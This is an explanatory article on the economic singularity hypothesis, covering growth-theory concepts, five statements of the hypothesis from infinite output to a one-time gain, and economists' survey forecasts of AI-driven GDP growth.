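# The economic singularity hypothesis: its strong and weaker statements, and the evidence on each

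## What an economic singularity is, and the growth economics behind the idea

An economic singularity is a hypothetical boundary in the progress of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) after which economic growth rises rapidly. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, introduced the term to economics in a working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the final version in 2021. Growth past the boundary "will accelerate sharply" in the 2015 text and "will rise rapidly" in the 2017 revision. In both, the cause is a stream of improvements that come ever faster and spread from information technology to everything else. Neither version specifies how high the growth rate goes or whether it ever stops rising, and people who use the term have made very different assumptions about both.

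Nordhaus presented the singularity as the opposite of stagnation, which economists have worried about for much longer, from Malthus to Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that a decline in fundamental inventions may slow growth. Nordhaus's 2015 paper is "not a tract for or against" the singularity, and its tests on American data suggested that the singularity was not near.

The underlying idea came from outside economics. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine about as bright as a small lizard and then, for much more money, one that matched a human baby. People would educate this second machine, show it how it was built and have it design a bigger and far cheaper successor. Good expected "explosive development in science" to follow. In 1965 Good gave the argument its lasting form: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at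 every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* tied the word to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Nordhaus's question is narrower because it concerns output, and very clever machines might exist without much effect on total production.

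Economists were slow to take up these ideas. In 1930, Keynes imagined people being eight times better off in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 2.1 percent a year. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of computer science, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thinks productivity probably would accelerate greatly if Simon was right about computers. Some growth models of the 1980s and 1990s could produce growth rates that tend to infinity, but economists treated this as a curiosity, partly because productivity growth was not speeding up. Interest has since grown somewhat. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, trace the more recent interest to a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that put Good's conjecture into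 a simple economic model. They also point to a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI, though signing it did not require expecting a singularity.

### The basic concepts

A handful of terms carry most of the argument, and a village bakery can illustrate all of them.

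Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rise after removing inflation. If a bakery were the whole economy and baked 100,000 loaves last year and 102,000 this year, growth would be 2 percent.

A production function is a formula that gives the output from any combination of capital (buildings, machines, software) and labour. For the bakery, it gives the number of loaves that a given number of ovens and bakers can produce.

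Diminishing returns to capital means that, with labour fixed, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. A lone baker gains more from a second oven than from a fifth, which mostly goes unused.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. For example, if bakers find a better order for their morning tasks, the same people and ovens produce more bread.

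The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of capital. If the bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and fuel, and spends $65 of it on wages, its labour share is 65 percent.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is low for bakers and ovens, but very high for bakers and machines that knead, shape and bake unaided.

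The simplest common production function, the Cobb–Douglas form, puts several of these together:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity. The exponent α is also the capital share when markets are competitive, and a third is a reasonable value. Doubling both ovens and bakers doubles the loaves. With α at a third, doubling the ovens alone adds only 26 percent, and doubling the loaves without adding bakers takes eight times as many ovens.

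Whether the elasticity is above or below one determines whether capital's share of income rises or falls when capital becomes cheaper relative to labour. Suppose the relative price of capital halves. With an elasticity of one (the Cobb–Douglas case), firms use twice as much capital per worker, and capital's share stays the same. With an elasticity of one half, they use only about 41 percent more, so capital's share falls. With an elasticity of two, they use four times as much, and capital's share rises. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, take the elasticity between capital and labour to be no greater than one today.

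### The regularities a singularity would break

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts" about growth, simplified patterns that a theory ought to reproduce. According to Jones and Romer (2010), they included sustained growth in output per worker and in capital per worker, a stable return on capital, a stable ratio of capital to output, and stable shares of income for capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek single out the roughly constant growth rate of output per person and the roughly constant labour share as the cornerstones of growth theory. A singularity would by definition end the constant growth rate. In most models it would also end the constant labour share, because the machines that drive growth do so by replacing labour.

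American GDP per person has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts it at about $3,000 in 1870 and over $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, which is nearly a seventeenfold rise. Wynne and Derr, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, get an average growth rate of 1.9 percent for 1870 to 2024. The rate varied, averaging 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it was 2.5 percent between 1950 and 1973 and 1.82 percent in the two decades after. GDP per person fell by almost a fifth in four years during the Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its old peak.

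Many major inventions arrived during this period without shifting the long-run growth rate, which seems to count against expecting AI to do so. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) offers another reading, that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, the past record alone cannot show what an unusually powerful technology would do. The steady growth is also fairly recent. By Jones's figures, living standards in Western Europe and the United States only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) still describes American growth as stable at roughly 2 percent for 150 years, and in the same sentence calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

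The labour share has been the less stable of the two. Jones finds that in American private business it averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 and had dropped to 61.3 percent by 2012. Jones was unsure whether this was a temporary effect of the recession or a more fundamental change. A fall of 4.5 points is a real departure from Kaldor's pattern, but it is far from a decline towards zero.

### Why growth is steady in the standard account

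A society that produces more can save more, invest the savings in capital such as machines, and so produce more again. Labour does not grow as fast as capital, which keeps this feedback loop from producing runaway growth.

Suppose people save 20 percent of output every year, 5 percent of the capital stock wears out every year, and the number of workers and the state of technology stay fixed. Start with capital worth two years' output. Saving then adds 10 percent to the capital stock, wear removes 5 percent, and capital grows by 5 percent. Because of diminishing returns, output grows only a third as fast, so capital rises relative to output. Once capital is worth four years' output, saving 20 percent of output adds exactly 5 percent to the capital stock, which is just enough to replace what wears out, and growth stops. Saving more would raise the level at which growth stops, but growth would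 still eventually stop.

If technology makes each worker 2 percent more effective every year, the effective workforce grows at that rate without any extra people, and capital no longer stops growing. Its value settles at a little under three years' output, because saving must now cover 5 percent wear plus 2 percent growth. From then on, capital, output and output per person all grow at 2 percent a year, and the labour share stays constant. Economists call this a balanced growth path. For comparison, Jones reports that the total American capital stock, including housing and public works, is worth about three years of GDP.

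In this account, growth comes from labour-augmenting technology, meaning technology that acts as though there were more workers, and capital grows in response. Trammell and Korinek argue that progress takes this form because labour is the scarce input that limits output, so inventions that make it more productive tend to be the most profitable. Historical growth accounting fits this reasonably well. Of the 2.5 percent yearly growth in American output per hour between 1948 and 2013, Jones attributes 2.0 points to TFP, 0.3 to education and other changes in the workforce, and 0.1 to a higher ratio of capital to output. The capital figure is small partly because Jones credits to TFP the extra capital that better technology leads to. TFP is also a residual, the growth that remains after subtracting everything measurable, and economists have long called it a "measure of our ignorance". The standard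 account explains why growth is steady if technology improves steadily, but it is less able to explain why technology should have improved at 2 percent a year rather than 1 or 4.

The singularity hypothesis starts from the idea that labour is the bottleneck. If machines could do the workers' jobs, saving would add to the effective workforce as well as to its equipment. In the example above, without diminishing returns and with capital still at two years' output, the economy would grow at 5 percent a year indefinitely, even with no improvement in technology. Nordhaus frames the same issue as how readily information can substitute for "stuff", his term for labour, energy, natural resources and other conventional inputs. If it can do so easily, growth rises, perhaps extremely fast. If it cannot, he argues, better information technology "will eventually be irrelevant to the economy", however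 cheap computing becomes, because people still need things that information cannot replace, such as food.

### What different growth rates amount to

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to very large differences in output within a working life. At a constant rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer when growth is slow.

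| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times | about 590 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | about 9,700 times |

A rise in annual growth from 2 to 4.7 percent would, within one generation, make living standards more than twice as high as on the present trend, provided both figures are per person. Total GDP also grows with population, so forecasts for GDP and GDP per person are not interchangeable. "Explosive growth" refers to rates of 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times today's. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in world output.

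All the rates in the table are constant. If growth instead sped up so that each doubling took half as long as the one before (35 years, then 17.5, then 8.75 and so on), infinitely many doublings would take only 70 years in total. Output would have no finite value at the end of that time, which is what mathematicians call a singularity. If the doubling times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of 35 years and so on, the growth rate would still rise without limit, but so would the total time, and output would be finite on every date. Output also stays finite under constant growth, though at 30 percent a year it would reach about 95 million times its starting level after 70 years.

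## Five statements of the hypothesis, from infinite output to a one-time gain

Claims about what happens to growth past Nordhaus's boundary range very widely. In order of strength, the main ones are:

1. Output becomes infinite at a finite date.
2. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date.
3. Growth becomes explosive, at about ten times today's rate (roughly 20 to 30 percent a year), and then rises no further.
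4. Growth rises to perhaps 4 or 5 percent a year and stays there.
5. Output rises once to a higher level, after which growth returns to its old rate.

The strong statement takes two forms, infinite output and a growth rate that rises without limit. Explosive growth and a lasting rise in growth to 4 or 5 percent are both weaker statements, but they differ so much that the growth rate always needs stating. A one-time gain is hardly a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, because it leaves long-run growth unchanged. It is included because growth is faster during the gain, and a ten-year forecast may be too short to distinguish it from a lasting rise.

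An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review has a similar list, from a permanently higher growth rate to infinite output. They compare the permanent rise with the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year. They also allow that AI could instead lower growth, perhaps even below zero.

### Infinite output at a finite date

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call the two strongest claims "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate increases without bound but stays finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

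A single equation is enough to produce the second type. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that output rises in proportion to it. The speed at which A rises, written dA/dt, depends on how high A already is:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+φ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × A^φ, so the path of growth depends on the sign of φ. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If φ is zero, the growth rate stays constant at c. If φ is positive, each advance speeds up the next, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson and colleagues describe the same three cases in terms of returns to scale in improving machines.

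Take c = 0.02 and φ = 0.5, and start with A equal to 1. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02 × A^1.5, and the growth rate is 0.02 times the square root of A. Growth starts at 2 percent, reaches 4 percent when A has quadrupled, and reaches 20 percent when A is 100 times its starting level. Solving the equation shows when this happens:

A = 1 / (1 − t/100)²

Here t is the number of years since the start. In year 100 the bracket is zero, and A has no finite value. The table compares this path with constant growth of 2 percent and 20 percent, with continuous compounding in all three cases.

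| Year | Growth rate on the accelerating path | Level on the accelerating path | Level at constant 2% | Level at constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 | about 66 million |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 | about 400 million |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 | about 490 million |

In year 50, halfway to the date when its output becomes infinite, the accelerating economy is only about one and a half times as large as the one that kept growing at 2 percent. Anyone looking at its growth figures then could easily mistake them for a lasting rise to 4 percent. An economy growing at a constant 20 percent stays far ahead for nearly the whole century, and the accelerating one overtakes it less than two days before the end of year 100. The list above therefore ranks the statements by where growth ends up, and over any period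 that people plan for, a weaker statement can imply far more output than a stronger one.

The time until the singularity also depends strongly on φ. It equals 1 divided by the product of φ and the starting growth rate, so with growth of 2 percent a year today, the singularity is 50 years away if φ is 1, 100 years away if φ is 0.5, and 500 years away if φ is 0.1.

Output cannot be infinite, so the date is best read as the latest point by which something left out of the equation must have slowed growth. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a well-known example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. That year has come, and the population is a little over eight billion because growth slowed long before then.

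### Growth without limit that is never infinite

For the milder explosion, Aghion and colleagues suppose that machines do every task in producing goods while technology goes on improving at a steady rate. Output is then A × K, with no diminishing returns to capital, and it grows at the rate

g + s × A − δ

where g is the growth rate of technology, s the share of output that people save and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. In the previous section's example, s was 20 percent, δ was 5 percent and A was 0.5, which gave growth of 5 percent a year without any technical progress. If technology also improves by 2 percent a year, growth starts at 7 percent. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 17 percent, and after 70 years it is 37 percent. The rate has no ceiling, yet on every date it is an ordinary finite number.

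If machines also take over all research and φ is positive, the same authors get infinite output at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, written for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this result is harder to achieve than recent economic modelling suggests. Ord's subject is AI capability, but the reasoning also applies to output. The result depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes, from a better AI system to the still better one that it helps to build. If every round took at least a month, a century would contain at most 1,200 rounds, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential without output becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord considers such growth paths important and neglected, and the strong statement looks least far-fetched in this form.

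### Explosive growth, a lasting rise and a one-time gain

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful definition of explosive growth. It occurs when inflation-adjusted gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any previous year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes a rapid recovery from a catastrophe.

Whether explosive growth has a limit can depend on one assumption. Trammell and Korinek model a fully automated economy with an input in fixed supply, which they call land and which earns 5 percent of income. Growth then settles at 20 times the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), so TFP growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 20 percent. With today's capital share of about a third, the same TFP growth gives output growth of only 1.5 percent. Without land, the growth rate would keep rising for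 ever, but Trammell and Korinek call the difference a "technicality" when land's share is small.

Sources define "explosive" differently. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* uses it for accelerating growth, whatever the rate. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 to 3 percent over a century, and kept rising, would be explosive in that sense but would fall far short of Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

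A lasting rise in annual growth to 4 or 5 percent is closer to familiar forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the AI company Anthropic, cites a group of estimates that put the extra labour-productivity growth at roughly 1.5 percentage points a year. Added to 2 percent growth, that makes 3.5 percent. How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as its size. If it ends after ten years, output stays about 16 percent higher than it would have been, which is a one-time gain. If it continues for 35 years, output is about 67 percent higher by then, and the gap is still widening.

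Aghion and colleagues show how even AI that does research could produce only a one-time gain. If machines take over a larger share of research tasks, but that share then stops rising and the remaining human tasks are essential, human researchers are still the scarce input. The economy ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had, but with its old long-run growth rate, unless past discoveries make those researchers proportionately more productive.

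A one-time gain can be large. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that very rapid automation could cause a large surge in output that might prove temporary. If output rose tenfold in a decade and then went back to growing at 2 percent a year, growth would have averaged 26 percent a year for that decade. This would nearly meet an informal definition of the singularity hypothesis by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, which requires the economy to grow by more than a factor of ten in a decade. Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, is also hard to place on the list, because the statement it supports depends on what happens to growth after 2030.

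### Accelerating growth and accelerated growth

The strong statement describes accelerating growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The statements about explosive growth and a lasting rise to 4 or 5 percent describe accelerated growth, in which the rate moves to a higher level and stays there. In everyday language, "accelerate" can describe either pattern, so Nordhaus's 2015 phrase, that growth "will accelerate sharply", is ambiguous.

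In May 2024, Thorstad insisted on the difference between accelerated and accelerating growth in the comments under Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch AI, had argued there that standard growth models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most economically useful work and output can buy more AI workers. Sevilla added that even on weaker assumptions, growth could be up to ten times that of today's leading economies, and that China had already grown 10 percent a year in the 2000s. Thorstad replied that a tenfold higher growth rate is accelerated growth, while the singularity hypothesis is about accelerating growth, and that a steady 10 percent a year is just exponential growth. However, Thorstad's own paper uses "accelerated growth" to mean accelerating growth when it defines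 the hypothesis.

Economists measure growth in proportion to existing output, so exponential growth has a constant rate, though it can seem to accelerate because the yearly additions get bigger. A bakery that makes 100,000 loaves a year and grows by 2 percent a year adds 2,000 loaves in the first year and about 4,000 a year after 35 years. An exponential curve also has no boundary to cross, because every 35 years of growth at 2 percent multiply output by the same amount. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

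The distinction is harder to draw in real data than in a model. A rise from 2 to 20 percent takes time, and growth accelerates while it happens, so people living through it could not tell from the growth figures alone whether the rise would stop. In the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related difficulty about the past. Thorstad had described history as a shift from slower to faster modes of growth, with no acceleration within any mode, and Greenblatt answered that this sounds very similar to growth that has accelerated over time.

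### Dates, conditions, places and measures

Two people can agree on one of the five statements and still be making different claims.

A singularity date may refer to the start of the new regime or to the moment output becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues think that Vernor Vinge predicted infinite output in finite time, while Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date of around 2045, seems to expect growth to begin rising without limit. In the worked example, the same path could yield a date of year 0, when the feedback begins, year 90, when growth becomes explosive, or year 100, when output becomes infinite. Claims about the near future are easier to check. Kurzweil once argued that the American economy could safely move to growth above 3.5 percent in less than a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* compares this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024, which fell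 short in most years.

Many claims are also conditional on AI that can do all or nearly all human work. All of Trammell and Korinek's claims are, and they give no probability for any scenario. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put a 30 percent probability on explosive growth this century *given* sufficiently advanced AI. Someone who accepted that figure, but thought such AI only 50 percent likely to arrive and explosive growth impossible without it, should put the overall chance at 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen by the end of the century, so their estimate already includes the chance that the automation never arrives. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace most of the gap between high and low GDP forecasts to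 this condition, because AI researchers expect machines with general human abilities and most economists do not. Much of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about whether such AI will arrive.

Erdil and Besiroglu's definition covers the whole world, whereas many growth models describe a single economy at the technological frontier. If countries with a quarter of world output grew by 20 percent a year and the rest by 3 percent, world output would at first grow by only about 7 percent. Aghion and colleagues think such a split is possible because poorer countries might not be able to borrow enough to buy the most capable machines. China's 10 percent growth is a weak precedent for fast growth at the frontier, because a country that is catching up can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere.

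Most statements of the hypothesis concern real GDP, whose growth rate is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that GDP growth can slow down even while an economy's productive capacity, in the ordinary sense, greatly accelerates. Suppose that half of all spending goes on goods whose quantity grows by 30 percent a year and half on goods whose quantity grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by 16 percent. If people shift their spending until the fast-growing goods take only a tenth of it, GDP growth drops to 4.8 percent, although the quantity of each kind of good is growing as fast as before. GDP growth could therefore be only about 5 percent during a change that people living through it would call a singularity.

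Explosive GDP growth might leave many people no better off if the income went mainly to the owners of machines. O'Neill and colleagues hold that extra income does little for wellbeing anyway once people's needs are met. Many economists dispute that view, but the concern about who receives the income does not depend on it.

### Machine intelligence and economic output

All five statements are about output, whereas the better-known singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad attacks, is about machine intelligence. It holds that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described will cause a fundamental break in human history. One defender, the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis's growth assumptions are far too ambitious, partly because good ideas become harder to find.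 A footnote in Thorstad's paper distinguishes the hypothesis from "weaker economic claims that, while highly contentious, merit serious consideration", and refers readers to Nordhaus.

In that footnote, "weaker" means less demanding than an intelligence explosion, while in the list of five it means less growth. Thorstad does not specify which economic claims deserve consideration, so the remark does not endorse infinite output, or even 20 percent growth. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics that Tom Davidson co-wrote, adds a third usage by dividing the intelligence claim itself into weak and strong versions. It defends the weak version as much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

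A technological singularity could happen without an economic one, and the reverse is also possible, although innovation does drive growth. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the forum discussion, saw no real distinction between the two, since economists generally regard innovation as the main source of long-run growth. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system whose cognitive ability becomes infinite in finite time. If production still requires physical tasks that the system cannot greatly improve, the effect on output may be modest. If the system can also vastly speed up invention in physical technology, output explodes too. Machines no smarter than people could also raise output enormously if factories could produce them cheaply and in unlimited numbers. Riley Harris, who wrote the summary, pointed out that automating most human work would not by itself show that AI could overpower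 humanity.

Thorstad is therefore right to separate the two claims, but the verdict on the economic ones is too broad. Thorstad told Sevilla that economists generally regard the economic singularity as "a fringe view", though many think it worth discussing. Several of the estimates that Anthropic cites, including those from Goldman Sachs economists and the McKinsey Global Institute, put growth within a percentage point of 4 percent while the gains last, so "fringe" can apply only to the stronger statements on the list.

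## What economists forecast

Economists' own forecasts offer a check on Thorstad's claim that the economic singularity is a fringe view among them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed set in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

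The team asked how fast American GDP would grow, on average, from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049. Each respondent gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress. No question mentioned a singularity, so readers have to infer respondents' views on the five statements from their growth forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average and the economists received $100 an hour, so their answers probably reflect more thought than answers to a typical opinion poll.

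### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, not whether anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as the professionals who do the job now and costs no more than their pay. The team reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use.

Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people.

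Under moderate progress, AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and drafts novels that a mainstream publisher would accept with ordinary editing. Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can, and household robots work as fast as people do.

In the rapid-progress scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months, and AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. Factory robots perform the full range of tasks, and household robots wash dishes and fix plumbing. People still set the overall direction, so the scenario falls slightly short of the full automation on which most claims of explosive growth depend.

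On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent probability, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent, or 61 percent for moderate and rapid combined. AI experts gave rapid progress a slightly higher probability, 16.1 percent, while superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

These probabilities may already be out of date. A separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with a median of 10 percent in the main survey. The two samples differ, so the later date may not fully explain the gap. Both surveys closed before most of the AI progress of 2026.

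### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the medians of respondents' 10th and 90th percentiles, the rates they thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Range for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
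|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists expect considerable progress in AI but growth of only 2.5 percent a year, barely above the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, gives their reasons. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains, or noted how long power plants and data centres take to build. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

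The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent annual GDP growth for 2045–2049 is less conservative than it looks. It is about a percentage point above the two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. AI may not explain the whole gap, because the economists forecast 2.0 percent even if AI progress is slow. American GDP grew by about 4.1 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then than it is now, so growth of 3.5 percent in the 2040s could mean a larger yearly gain per person than in the post-war boom.

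The economists expect bigger changes in who receives the income. Under rapid progress, their median forecast for the labour share in American business is 45 percent in 2050, down from about 55 percent in 2025. AI experts forecast 40 percent. A ten-point fall would be more than twice what Jones found in the years up to 2012, on a somewhat different measure. The economists' growth forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be about 25 percent larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast, but they expect median household income to be only about 7 percent higher, at $100,000 instead of roughly $93,000.

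### Which statements the answers reject

Economists reject explosive growth of 20 to 30 percent a year as a central forecast. No group's median comes close to that, even under rapid progress.

The forecasts give more support to a lasting rise in growth to 4 or 5 percent. Economists do not expect this in their overall forecasts, but assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of them forecast at least 4.5 percent for the late 2040s, and the AI experts' median is above 5 percent. The answers also fit a one-time gain in output well. One economist wrote that AI's effect on the level of output would mostly have occurred within 25 years. Another expected growth to drop back once industries had adopted the technology, so that a boom in the early 2040s would mean slower growth in the late 2040s.

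That second comment points to a gap in the survey, which did not require anyone to forecast growth for 2030 to 2044. A respondent who expected a very large boom in the 2030s, followed by a return to normal growth, could have given modest numbers for both periods the survey asked about.

The forecasts are also a weaker test of the strong statement than they seem. They are inconsistent with infinite output by 2050, but in the earlier worked example, where growth starts at 2 percent and output becomes infinite after 100 years, growth is only about 2.6 percent in year 22. An economist who expected that path could have given almost the same forecast for 2045–2049 as the median. The written reasons are better evidence that most of these economists reject accelerating growth, because the economists cite historical averages, slow adoption and gains that fade. Their median forecast under rapid progress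 also rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent between the two periods, which looks like growth that has moved to a higher level and stayed there.

A person can think explosive growth improbable without dismissing it, so less likely outcomes matter too. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each respondent's percentiles and pooled the curves. For economists under rapid progress, the 90th percentile of the pooled distribution is 8.43 percent growth in 2045–2049, and the chance of growth above 10 percent is about 5 percent, according to their chart. Without any assumption about AI, that chance is about 1 percent. For AI experts, it is roughly 10 percent under rapid progress and 1.4 percent without any assumption about AI.

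These are the chances of growth above 10 percent, which is only half the lower end of explosive growth. A bell curve also has thin tails, so it may understate the chance of very high growth given by people who expect the economy to either change completely or hardly change at all. One economist described the best case for 2050 as "material utopia for all", entered it as 20 percent growth, and gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe that would wipe out the economy. A quarter of AI experts gave 10 percent or more as their central forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress. Explosive growth can fairly be called a fringe prediction among economists, but these economists do consider 10 percent growth possible.

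### How far the sample represents economists

The team invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. After checking credentials, it kept 69 economists, only two of them from its category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. People willing to spend a working day forecasting the effects of AI may well take the subject more seriously than colleagues who ignored the invitation.

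The economists who took part were also younger, more often European and less published than those invited. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups by experience and region, the median forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. Experienced economists in North America therefore probably make lower forecasts than the typical respondent, and a survey with many more of them might have produced an even lower median.

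Two features of the survey's design could have pulled forecasts toward familiar growth rates. The forecasting screen showed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. The team also flagged growth forecasts above 30 percent, the threshold in Davidson's definition of explosive growth, as possible mistakes, although respondents could keep them.

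In 2025 the Clark Center asked its panel of leading American economists whether AI would substantially increase growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most panellists agreed on the direction of the effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size. An economist who expects 3 percent growth and one who expects 30 percent could both agree that the increase will be "substantial", so a poll like this cannot show which of the weaker statements economists accept.

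### A longer horizon

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that addressed explosive growth more directly. Superforecasters and specialists in various fields made forecasts about the rest of the century, then tried to persuade one another. Among other things, they estimated the chance of growth above 15 percent in any year before 2100. Superforecasters lowered their estimate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent over the tournament, while AI experts stayed at 25 percent, so discussion did not bring the two groups closer.

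A single year of growth above 15 percent would be enough, so a brief surge or even a rebound from a disaster could count. This condition is easier to meet than Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. The deadline is also fifty years after the 2026 survey's horizon ends, which gives powerful AI more time to arrive and spread. The superforecasters still put the chance at only about one in forty.

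The institute later tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side had moved far. The collaboration was about catastrophe rather than growth, but the result makes it less likely that the tournament's gap on growth came from a misunderstanding that a longer conversation would have cleared up.

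### What the forecasters disagree about

People could disagree about future growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. O'Neill and colleagues favour the first explanation. So does the economist Tom Cunningham, whom Karger and colleagues quote as concluding that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

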